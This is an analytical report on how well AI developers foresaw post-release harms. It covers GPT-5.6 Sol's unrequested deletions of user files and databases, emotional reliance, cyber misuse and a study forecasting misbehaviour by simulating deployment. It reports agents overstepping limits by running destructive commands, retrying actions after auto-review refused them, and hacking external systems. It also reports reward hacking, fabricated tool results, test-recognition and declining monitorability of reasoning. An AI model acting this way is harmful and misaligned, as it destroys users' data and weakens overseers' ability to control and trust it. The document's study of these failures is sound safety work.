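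Some failures fit none of the four causes. OpenAI's testers had doubts, and the company launched anyway. At X, if the former employees are right, safety staff gave clear warnings that management ignored. More tests would not have solved either problem unless someone had the authority to stop the release based on the results.

Someone had imagined each of the three harms in enough detail to have changed the safeguards. But these cases can't show that unimagined harms are rare. They are famous, and an auditor can trace them because companies, researchers or employees had already written or spoken about the danger. A harm that nobody had thought of would leave no such record. "Calculator hacking", an odd form of cheating that OpenAI discovered in GPT-5.1, may be a better example of an unimagined harm, although cheating in general was a familiar risk.

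## Tracing harms that were named before release and still occurred

Some harms occur even though the developer described them in writing beforehand. In these cases, the auditor has to find out who received the warning, what they could have done about it, and why it didn't lead to a working safeguard.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's file deletions

On 26 June 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published that day, warned that the new models went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5 did, sometimes taking actions nobody had asked for, "though absolute rates remain low". The general release followed on 9 July, with a fuller card that repeated the warning.

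The July card included an example from inside OpenAI. A user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers on a remote server). Sol couldn't find machines with those names where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone.

OpenAI had also tested Sol for a related fault by planting a user's own changes among the files in programming tasks and measuring how often Sol avoided overwriting them. Sol scored 0.83 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88. OpenAI described Sol as still strong at this, but its failure rate was 17%, about 40% higher than GPT-5.5's 12%. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be cautious about overwriting. It dropped these for GPT-5.6 and relied on training, because it wanted the models to work more independently.

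On 10 July, the day after the general release, the investor Matt Shumer reported that Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, he had asked for a cleanup in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using its "Ultra" mode, in which Sol passes parts of a job to other agents. One of those agents, meant to review the work, deleted his home folder. Shumer stopped it after it had done most of the damage.

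Three days later the developer Bruno Lemos reported losing a production database, the live data behind a working product. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a screenshot of a message from Sol stating that it had mistakenly run "destructive integration tests", which emptied the tables. A third developer, Joey Kudish, also lost files but had backups.

On 16 July, OpenAI explained the deletions in a statement by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said they most commonly happened in full-access mode, which lets the agent change anything on the computer, when two protections were off. These were the sandbox, which confines the agent to chosen folders, and auto-review, in which a second agent checks risky actions. Sol would try to set up a temporary folder by changing HOME, the setting that tells programs where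 the user's own folder is. It then deleted the real home folder in what Sottiaux called "an honest mistake".

This explains Shumer's loss but not Lemos's, which came from running the wrong tests. According to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*, Sottiaux promised new instructions for the model, more encouragement for users to choose safer permissions, and additional safeguards.

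OpenAI made the main repair in August. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that Codex now checks the target of every deletion command before running it. OpenAI also fixed a flaw that could turn on full-access mode unintentionally. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that OpenAI told Codex not to reuse settings such as HOME and trained the models further against destructive behaviour. Both are second-hand summaries, but they agree about the stronger checks. The new instructions resemble the cautious prompting that OpenAI had dropped, although nobody has shown that the old prompts would have prevented the error.

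### What the warning achieved

A fair description of the harm is that Sol, while working as a coding agent, destroyed data that the user had not asked it to destroy. This reaches "tested" on the five-grade scale because OpenAI had run a deployment simulation based on its own staff's coding work and found that Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's examples included deleting cloud data without approval. The harm does not reach "forecast with a rate", because OpenAI cautioned that results from internal use do not directly measure safety outside the company.

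This is much better foresight than in the cases of GPT-4o's flattery or Grok's images, but it is hard to identify any deletion that the warning prevented.

The warning was on the card's first page, but in the second half of a paragraph that began with cybersecurity. The example of the virtual machines and the advice to supervise Sol came about 17 pages later. Most people who start a job in Codex probably never open the card, though nobody has published figures on how many users read it. Others found the warning after the deletions, and the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) mentions it.

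Even a careful reader would have learned only some of the conditions that mattered:

| Condition | In OpenAI's warning about coding agents? | Role in the deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | Yes | Unclear |
| High reasoning effort, or instructions to persist | Yes | Possible: Shumer used Ultra mode |
| Full access without the sandbox or auto-review | No | Present in the most common cases |
| Changing the HOME setting | No | Direct cause in the most common cases |

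OpenAI advised users to supervise the agent, particularly on long tasks. Supervision helps catch a bad design decision, but a deletion command can do damage in seconds, and Shumer did intervene. Advice to keep the sandbox on and make a backup would have protected more people.

OpenAI could hardly have predicted the exact error with the HOME setting, but it knew about the danger of full access. In April, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) had explained on the company's research blog, in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, that constant approval requests frustrate users. Some then switch to full-access mode, where the computer enforces no rules on the agent.

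Users had reported similar losses. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that Codex, running GPT-5.4 with full access, deleted files from the user's desktop and several project folders on 7 March. Another user in the thread asked Codex to remove unnecessary project files and reported losing 700 gigabytes. Nobody seems to have verified these posts, but they describe the same kind of loss months before Sol came out, and one involves the same full-access mode. Anyone who combined them with the April article and the preview card could have written a far more useful warning.

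### Whether low rates justified the release

There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's decision. Every coding agent makes mistakes, and most of the misbehaviour OpenAI found was minor, such as overstating how well a task had gone. Developers could not release anything if they first had to eliminate every unwanted action.

The company later said in its defence that deletions were extremely rare and that it had investigated only "a handful" of reports. Vaughan (2026) supports part of this defence in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, a blog post critical of OpenAI, writing that none of the reported deletions had happened inside the sandbox or in a mode that required approval. Users who left the protections on were apparently safe from this fault.

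However, the number of reports is weak evidence that these losses are rare. People who lose only a few files, or who have a backup, may never report the loss. A low rate per task can also produce many cases once many people use the model. OpenAI's estimate also came from its own staff, who may work differently from its customers.

Users who switched off the protections are only partly to blame, since OpenAI offered full access as a normal option. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that the company accepted that the deletions should not happen even in full-access mode. The August fix also suggests that some people may have been in that mode without choosing it.

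Whether a rate counts as "low" also depends on how much damage the behavior does and how hard it is to prevent. A low rate of overconfident summaries is tolerable because the user can check them. Deleting a home folder may be irreversible, and checking the target of a deletion command takes only modest engineering. OpenAI had such a check in place within about six weeks of the release. The low rate was a good enough reason to release Sol, but not to leave out that check.

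Later tests give a better idea of how much the safeguards matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports results from simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of these tests when it had no policy on when to ask for confirmation, and in none when it had the policy that users get by default. The tests were deliberately difficult, so 2.9% is not an estimate of how often Sol takes destructive actions in everyday use.

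Other safeguards were less dependable. After auto-review refused an action, Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of tests at the highest reasoning effort, mostly by retrying a similar command. GPT-6 Astra never did so. In a simulation of internal coding work, Astra also received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol.

Complaints continued with the newer GPT-6 Sol. A user called lasertiger, in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, blamed the model for more than $10,000 of damage to a server. This is one person's account, so it doesn't show how common such losses are.

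### Emotional reliance on chatbots

Emotional reliance builds up over months, so OpenAI had longer to act on its warning than it had with the deletions.

In its GPT-4o system card, published in August 2024, OpenAI warned that people might form social relationships with the model and feel less need for human company, which might help lonely people but could damage healthy relationships. Some early testers had said things to the model that suggested a bond, such as that this was their last day together. OpenAI said these cases appeared harmless but called for research on longer use. Much of the discussion concerned the new voice feature. People had been using GPT-4o by text since May, so for them the warning came three months after release.

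In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that over several months ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility and has said in court that ChatGPT directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. In November 2025, other plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits against the company in California, four of them over suicides.

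In October 2025, between these lawsuits, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15%, possibly including some of the same people, showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

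The estimates show that even a very small share of users can be a large number of vulnerable people, which is a good reason to test specifically how the model treats them. The 1.2 million figure is not a count of ChatGPT's victims, since many of those people would have been suicidal without it and some may have found its answers helpful.

The grade depends on how the harm is described. If the harm is a user's emotional dependence on GPT-4o, the card specified it for this model. The lawsuits describe a worse harm, in which the model encouraged a suicidal person over a long series of conversations and drew them away from people who could help. Preventing that would take different safeguards, such as tests of very long conversations and a way to bring in a parent or a crisis service. OpenAI's passage on emotional reliance covered neither suicide nor encouragement by the model, so "named in general"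 is the fairer grade.

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Its standard tests check only the last answer in a conversation. For the newer ones, a program plays a troubled user over many messages, and OpenAI checks every answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the versions of Sol and Luna that it introduced into ChatGPT in August 2026, gives these results:

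| Share of answers that followed policy | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 98.7% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 81.6% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

The share of answers about self-harm that broke the policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI still released the model, having seen no increase in bad answers in a trial with real users. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two results differed.

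In April 2025, OpenAI had also given more weight to a user trial than to a worrying sign from its testers. The later decision is easier to defend because the trial measured the behaviour in question, the test consisted of deliberately hard cases, and OpenAI published the decline. But a trial may include too few people in crisis to reveal a problem that affects only them, and OpenAI did not give the trial's size in the card. According to the September card, GPT-6 Astra did better than Sol on both tests.

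The August card was also the first in which OpenAI published separate tests for users under 18, including one on emotional reliance. The card came out two years after the GPT-4o card and a year after the Raine lawsuit.

### Criminal and state use in cyberattacks

For years, developers have named cyber misuse as a risk and tested for it. OpenAI wrote in its March 2023 system card for GPT-4 that the model could help draft deceptive emails and explain some software weaknesses, but was poor at turning those weaknesses into working attacks.

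Two reports that Anthropic published in 2025 show how far misuse of its Claude models had advanced. In August it described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November it described a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations by a group that it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work, but some outside security researchers doubted this and complained that the company had published too little technical evidence.

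The cards correctly identified the kind of harm but were less useful for predicting when it would become serious. Anthropic said that it had expected these abilities to grow but that the speed had stood out. One reason may be that many of the tests recorded whether a model solved a fixed problem, whereas a real attacker chooses the target, supplies tools and corrects the model's mistakes. A model that cannot complete an attack alone may still save a skilled criminal weeks of work.

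Predictions about autonomous attacks also go out of date quickly. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.6 cards that the models had been unable to carry out complete attacks on well-protected targets by themselves. Less than two months after the July card, it released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

OpenAI designed its safeguards for GPT-5.6 mainly to make large-scale misuse by people harder. But in July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke into systems at Hugging Face without the company's knowledge, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

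Not every cyberattack is a failure to act on a warning. Defenders need many of the same skills as attackers, so a developer that blocked all work using those skills would leave defenders worse off. OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 to be better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at exploiting them in real attacks. Developers can realistically aim to make attacks fewer and less damaging. OpenAI did at least act on this danger before release, and it estimates that the safeguards on Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models.

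### Why naming a harm does not prevent it

A developer may warn of a harm without making anyone responsible for preventing it. In the July card, OpenAI described work on Sol's overreach as a major focus of research "for future models", spread across its safety, alignment and post-training teams. For the model it was about to release, it advised users to supervise. OpenAI may have assigned the problem to somebody internally, but nothing in that passage commits anyone to fixing it before release. The GPT-4o card had the same weakness. It promised to study emotional reliance, which doesn't oblige anyone to change the product even if the study finds harm.

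Thresholds based on averages can obscure the risk to the most vulnerable users. The deletions were concentrated among users with full access, and the worst effects of emotional reliance probably fall on a small number of people in crisis. If an agent destroys data in one of every 100,000 tasks, and every loss occurs in the tenth of tasks run with full access, the rate for those tasks is one in 10,000. A developer that sets a limit only on the average may never notice that this rate is ten times higher.

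Combining different qualities in one score can also hide a difference in harm. OpenAI's overwriting test also produced a combined score for finishing the task correctly without overwriting anything, and Sol and GPT-5.5 tied at 0.44. Sol overwrote users' changes more often, but this was offset by its higher rate of finishing the task correctly when it didn't overwrite anything, which was 53% compared with 50% for GPT-5.5. That may be acceptable to someone whose files are all backed up, but not to someone who could lose the only copy.

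Users can also turn safeguards off, and badly designed ones encourage them to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), published three months before the deletions, notes that agents had already wiped entire drives and describes how frequent prompts tire people until they approve everything automatically. More prompts would therefore have been a poor remedy. Users can much more easily tolerate a check that runs in every mode and interrupts only when the agent is about to delete something outside its task. The August repair was a step toward such a check.

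Commercial pressure is harder to document. On the day of the general release, OpenAI also launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that works across a customer's apps and files. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was promoting Sol as cheaper to run on coding tasks. Customers pay for agents that complete tasks on their own, so every pause for confirmation makes the product a little less attractive. No public document shows that commercial pressure decided how OpenAI handled the risk of deletions.

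OpenAI did keep Sol's cyber safeguards, even though it admitted that they would obstruct some legitimate users. Its Preparedness Framework covers cyber misuse but not the loss of a home folder. The company foresaw both dangers and protected more strongly against cyber misuse, which a binding rule covered.

For Sol, such a rule could have required the head of Codex to confirm before 9 July that no mode let the agent delete a home folder without asking.

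## Forecasting how often a model will misbehave after release

OpenAI warned about unwanted actions by GPT-5.6 Sol but didn't tell customers how often to expect them, so the file deletions that followed could not prove the warning right or wrong. If a forecast includes a rate, anyone with the usage data can check it against what happened.

To forecast how often a model will misbehave after release, OpenAI uses deployment simulation, which replays past conversations using the unreleased model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (July 2026), Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested how well the method works.

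### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI's usual tests are deliberately hard, so their error rates don't show how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. Deployment simulation uses ordinary conversations instead:

1. Sample past conversations. The researchers draw recent conversations with the current model at random, after software has removed identifying details. In one of them, say, a user has asked about museums in Vienna and now wants the total price of tickets for a family of five.
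2. Remove the old reply. They keep the conversation up to the question about tickets and delete the current model's answer, along with everything after it.
3. Generate a new reply. The unreleased model answers the same question, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
4. Search for new misbehaviour. A program looks through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody at the company is tracking yet, and staff add any important ones to their list.
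5. Estimate rates. Another model grades each reply for every behaviour on the list, following instructions that the researchers have fixed beforehand. If 30 of 200,000 replies contain harassment, the forecast is 15 per 100,000.
6. Measure again after release. Once people are using the new model, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with it and compare the rates.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation. In early experiments, simulating several turns made no meaningful difference to the estimates.

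Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven involved forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment and encouraging emotional reliance. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a job. The researchers forecast GPT-5.4's rates of these behaviours before seeing the actual rates, and made the forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively.

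The study compared simulation with two simpler methods. One used the scores on difficult prompts that OpenAI already publishes in its system cards. The other used each behaviour's rate in the previous model as the forecast for the new one.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main measure of accuracy is the multiplicative error, the larger of the two rates divided by the smaller:

multiplicative error = max(forecast ÷ real rate, real rate ÷ forecast)

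The error is the ratio between the forecast rate and the real rate, with the larger divided by the smaller, so a perfect forecast has an error of 1. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5. A ratio is used because some behaviours are hundreds of times more common than others. Being wrong by 20 per 100,000 hardly matters if the real rate is 300, but it is a serious mistake if the real rate is 1.

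Simulation did best at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. OpenAI had difficult prompts for nine kinds of forbidden content, and in 13 cases the real rate of one kind changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 cases (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

Ties account for part of the gap. In three cases, all involving extremism, both the old and the new model had perfect scores on the difficult prompts, so the prompts predicted no change. Without these ties, simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven. The sample is also small, and the 95% Wilson intervals for all 13 cases run from 67% to 99% for simulation and from 29% to 77% for the difficult prompts. When smaller changes are included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases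 and the difficult prompts in 16.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error across the forecasts was 1.5, but the worst were far larger. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate | Error of forecast |
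|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The method's best result is in the second row, where the rate more than tripled and the researchers predicted the increase almost exactly. A forecast of no change would have missed it.

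Across all 20 behaviours, reusing GPT-5.2's rates predicted GPT-5.4's about as well as simulation did, with a median error of about 1.5 for either method. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, over 60 forecasts for three models. However, any method that can tell common behaviours from rare ones will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

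The researchers' own statistical test led to the same conclusion. It uses a score for how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were true. If *K* of *N* replies contain the behaviour and the forecast rate is *p*, then:

score = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N*

Simulation had the better (lower) score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse than that of assuming no change. The p-value was 0.66, so if the two methods were equally good, simulation would do at least this well about two times in three. Common behaviours influence this score most, so a few of them decided the result. Simulation's success with tool results almost exactly offset its failure with fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

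Simulation was more useful when a behaviour's rate changed a lot. It had the smaller error for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change a lot, so it can't choose the better method for each behaviour.

### When the forecasts were made

An auditor should also check the dates. OpenAI publicly registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The team first looked at the real rates the next day, then found and corrected two errors in the figures for the simpler methods.

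| Version of the analysis | p-value against assuming no change | p-value against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts that OpenAI fixed before release were not significantly better than either simpler method at the 0.05 level. The advantage over difficult prompts in the last row depends on changes made after release, and Williams and colleagues do not treat it as confirmed. They deserve credit for publishing all three versions, because outsiders needed the first two to see how much the result changed.

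To find the source of the errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 reply again to its own past conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates. For the behaviours with the worst forecasts, the simulated and real rates differed widely, so the errors came mainly from the simulated setting rather than from changes in what people asked. The team had run the model through different software from the real product, and has since fixed this. If the simulated setting had matched the real one perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21.

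That is encouraging, but a model's rate of misbehaviour can change after release. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI changes its instructions to a model during this time, which may explain some of the variation. The real rates for GPT-5.4 come from two weeks in March, so a forecast that was accurate then could have been wrong by May.

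### Calculator hacking

As far as OpenAI knows, only one new kind of misbehaviour appeared in ChatGPT conversations during this period. This was calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. A user who asks for the total price of museum tickets, for example, might assume that the figure came from the museum's website, when the model had only typed a sum into the browser. Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a reward in training without doing what the developer wanted.

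The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. When the researchers later simulated that release, their automatic search found it. OpenAI's summary states both that simulation surfaced the problem before release and that it would have done so. The second statement is correct, because the researchers ran the simulation after the release.

Finding one problem in retrospect is limited evidence that the search would find the next. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so the simulated replies contained many examples, and the people who judged the result already knew about the behaviour. Before release, staff would have had to recognise an odd use of the browser as a problem among everything else the search flagged.

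For GPT-5.4, the search of real conversations found no new misbehaviour, as the team had predicted. But the prediction covered only behaviours that occurred in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 replies. The team also assumed that the search catches anything that appears at least ten times in the sample. The best way to test this would be to plant invented misbehaviours in the sample and count how many the search finds.

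Knowing about a behaviour doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. Calculator hacking was already known by the time of GPT-5.4, but it still produced the largest error. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2. In July OpenAI reported no calculator hacking in its simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but after the earlier error that is only weak evidence that the behaviour has gone.

### Models that recognise tests

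Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its scores will make it look safer than it is. Replayed conversations should reduce this problem because they come from real users.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, they gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test or real use. Second, they searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it would deceive or disobey people. Third, they looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how people oversee the model.

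| Measure | Ordinary tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that the model classed as tests | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning that mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

The replayed conversations were close to the real ones on all three measures. For example, the model classed 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests. In most of the real conversations that it mistook for tests, users were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

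The figures in the first row show that the model can tell tests from real use when asked, but not that it did so while answering the test questions. Many of the tests also had obvious signs of being tests, such as exam-style questions.

Later models seem to suspect very often that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In an earlier test by the institute, described in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions. A developer that counts only the times its model mentions being tested could greatly underestimate how often the model recognises a test.

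It is less clear how much this changes behaviour, or in which direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice describes it as very tentative.

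In OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), six models behaved less safely in tests of long tasks than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect explanations of the test's purpose shifted its score substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

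These results can both be right, since they concern different models and tasks. They suggest that developers should measure the same behaviour in tests and in real use, and publish the difference. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has begun to track this difference. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for not doing enough of this. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 links the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made in 43% of audit transcripts, but cheema says the card does little or nothing to estimate whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe.

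### Simulating tools for agents

Agents are much harder to simulate than chatbots. One coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls, such as opening a file, running a program or looking something up online. The files and websites may have changed since the original conversation. The developer can't run an unreleased model on live systems, because it might delete the data the test is meant to protect.

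Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate the tools' responses. When the agent tries to open a file, for example, the second model writes what the computer would probably have returned. The researchers gave this model a record of the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and their responses, and read-only access to online services.

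The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A language model acting as judge saw a real and a simulated ending of the same session and had to pick the real one. Without the extra information, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had improved both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so the result may somewhat overstate the simulator's realism. When OpenAI repeated the comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Sol as the judge, the figure was 42%.

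There is some evidence that forecasts for agents are accurate. OpenAI's simulation of Sol showed an increase in seriously unwanted actions, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored its staff's real use of Sol. This is only a partial check, because some of the sessions replayed in the simulation came from staff already using an early version of Sol.

### Forecasts from public conversations

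Outside auditors can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can replay those in WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, when researchers offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models.

Forecasts based on WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, were less accurate than those based on recent private conversations, but still useful. They were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for the private conversations. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of about 24 or 4. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

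Outsiders also rarely see a model's raw reasoning, which the graders use to spot dishonesty. Without it, the average error for the misalignment behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though that may be due to chance. An auditor could use WildChat to look for large differences between companies' models, but not to check whether a developer's forecast of 15 per 100,000 should have been 20. Even the comparison between companies needs more testing, because WildChat consists of old ChatGPT conversations and may suit OpenAI's models best.

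### From a rate to a number of cases

Small rates are easier to judge as numbers of cases. Take OpenAI's forecast of 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns with Sol. If people have a billion turns with the model, a number assumed here for illustration, that makes:

8.6 ÷ 100,000 × 1,000,000,000 = 86,000 violations

If the forecast is off by up to a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the real number could be between about 57,000 and 129,000. If the error is as large as the one for calculator hacking, the real number could be 1.8 million.

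The forecast of 86,000 counts violations in the model's output, including any that other safeguards would then block. The number of victims could be much lower, because one user may cause many violations and an abusive message does little harm if nobody sends it to its target. Still, 86,000 is a better starting point than "low" for deciding how many complaints to prepare for.

OpenAI also forecast changes between models by comparing a simulation of Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so that faults in the method would affect both about equally. It predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and that bad responses on mental health would fall by about 40%. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. It did not adjust for testing many behaviours at once, so among 20 behaviours that had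 not changed, about two would still count as significant changes.

OpenAI could not use the GPT-5.6 card to compare the forecasts for GPT-5.5 fairly with what happened, because it had changed its simulation method too much in the meantime. It has promised to make such checks a priority for later cards.

The improvements to the method were probably worthwhile, but they left the earlier forecasts unchecked and make it hard to track a behaviour from one model to the next. GPT-5.4's actual rate of harassment in March was 63.4 per 100,000, about seven times the forecast for Sol. Readers of the card can't tell how much of that difference comes from better behaviour and how much from a new way of measuring. OpenAI could avoid this by keeping each old method working and running it on the new model's real conversations.

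### Harms that simulation misses

Replaying old conversations works only if people keep using the model in roughly the same way. Recent conversations would reflect a gradual shift, such as the growing use of ChatGPT for personal advice before April 2025, but not a sudden one. For example, if a new model is the first that can reliably check a contract, many people may start asking it to, and few of the old conversations will contain such a request.

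New tools cause the same difficulty. Replaying typed conversations in 2024 would have revealed little about how people might become attached to GPT-4o's voice. The sample may also omit existing products. The main study excluded Codex, the product in which Sol deleted users' files, as well as business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data.

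The forecast also can't capture slow effects on users, because the new model writes only one reply in each conversation and an older model wrote the rest. If the new model encouraged someone's delusion a little more each day for three months, each reply on its own might not break any rule. The measurement after release has the same weakness, since the graders again judge one reply at a time. To see such effects, a developer would have to follow the same people over months, with their consent.

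Simulation can wrongly predict whether a behavior will become more or less common. It predicted that replies encouraging emotional reliance would be slightly less common with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5.2, but they were about two and a half times as common. GPT-5.4 also did better than GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's long simulated conversations, scoring 98.5% on emotional reliance in the GPT-5.6 card, compared with 95.3%. However, OpenAI may have updated both models since the real measurements.

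The graders may also become less reliable. They detect some kinds of dishonesty by reading the model's reasoning, which works only while the reasoning reveals what the model is doing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If this trend continues, the forecast and measured rates of misbehaviour could both fall even though models misbehave just as often.

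Rare catastrophes are the hardest to forecast, because they may never appear in the sample. If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* simulated conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the sample has to be about this large:

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

A developer would need to sample about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. A sample of one million would have less than a 10% chance of containing a case. One case may not be enough, because the automatic search could overlook it. The developer would need about 157 million conversations for a 95% chance of at least ten cases, the number that OpenAI assumed its search would catch. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

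Williams and colleagues suggest sampling dangerous kinds of conversation more heavily and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. If all the failures occur in the 1% of conversations that concern medicines, the rate within that group is one in 100,000, so about 300,000 conversations about medicines would be enough. But the developer has to know in advance which kinds of conversation are dangerous, and it needs to have such conversations to sample. Even a perfect replay of ChatGPT conversations would not have predicted the break-in at Hugging Face, because it happened during OpenAI's own tests.

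## Judging whether foresight is improving

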